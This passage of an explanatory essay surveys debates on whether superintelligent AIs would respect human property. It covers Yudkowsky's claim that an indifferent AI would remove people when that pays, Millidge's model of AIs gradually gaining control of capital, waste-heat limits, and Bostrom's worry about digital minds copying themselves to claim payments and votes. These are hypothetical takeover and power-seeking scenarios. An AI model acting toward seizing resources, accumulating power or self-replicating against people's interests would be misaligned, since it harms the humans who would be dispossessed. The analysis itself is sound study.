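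Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that comparative advantage does not prove that the stronger party gains more by trading than by taking everything. Suppose trade with the people on a piece of land is worth 10 a year to an AI, but the AI could earn 1,000 a year by covering the land with machines. If removing the people costs 100, the AI will remove them. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky comparing reliance on human property law to waving a card that says "I OWN YOU" at the sea.

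Supporting people would take only a small share of the energy available. Shulman estimates that the Earth could sustain about a million watts of energy use per person, enough to run 50,000 AIs for everyone alive, each with the computing power of a human brain. People now use a fraction of 1 percent of that. Yudkowsky argues that needing so little would not protect people, because an AI would still need a reason to provide it. He compares the Earth's share of the Sun's light, which is less than a billionth, to the same fraction of a $170 billion fortune. That fraction is $77, and a billionaire does not give someone $77 just because they ask.

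Yudkowsky assumes that the AIs don't care about people at all and can take what they want without losing much. If they cared even slightly, they might spare people, since they would give up little by doing so. If several groups of AIs distrusted one another, each might also hesitate to be the first to break the law, which would make Hanson's argument more convincing. Yudkowsky's is more convincing if one system, or a group that can coordinate easily, is far stronger than everyone else.

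### How people could lose out without theft

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that AIs could gain control of people's capital without stealing it, because they would manage it and the human owners would understand less and less of what they were doing. Millidge compares these owners to the landed aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution, who began with much of the wealth but lost their leading position to people who understood the new industries better.

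Suppose people start with 90 percent of all capital and AIs with 10 percent. People spend some of their income and pay fees to AI managers, so their capital grows by 10 percent a year, while the AIs' capital grows by 15 percent. After about 50 years the AIs own half of all capital, and after a century they own about 90 percent. People's capital grows more than a hundredfold in the first 50 years, so nobody needs to be poor. But the AIs could outbid people for land and energy, and they would have more money to spend on influencing the law.

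Millidge's argument depends on AIs being able to own capital, or at least to control it for their own benefit. If the law forbids that and AI managers are loyal, the returns go to people, as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would remove that legal ban. Mowshowitz warns that AIs with property rights would end up with all the capital even if they respected everyone else's property rights. A government could let AIs own property and tax it, but only if it could still collect the tax.

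AIs could also harm people by what they did with their own property. Shulman notes that the Earth can only get rid of so much heat. If the machine economy produced more than that, the planet would become uninhabitable, whoever owned the land. People would therefore need a limit on waste heat as well as secure property.

Population growth is a different danger, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, explains that if every new person or digital mind receives something from a common pool, the population will probably grow until resources run short. The minds most inclined to copy themselves become the most numerous, and programs can multiply far faster than families.

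Suppose a country pays $12,000 a year to each of 340 million people and then gives digital minds an equal claim. If there are a million digital minds at first and their number doubles every month, there will be about 4.1 billion after a year. The same money would then give each recipient only about $920 a year. A reader in the group's discussion pointed out that votes raise a similar problem. If digital minds can vote and anyone can pay to copy them, the rich can buy elections.

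Bostrom's problem arises only if new minds automatically receive a share. Governments could avoid it by requiring anyone who creates a mind to support it from their own resources. People could also limit payments and votes to humans, but that would be hard to defend if digital minds had feelings and interests like ours. The rule would be easiest to adopt before such minds exist, because afterwards they might outnumber the people voting on it.
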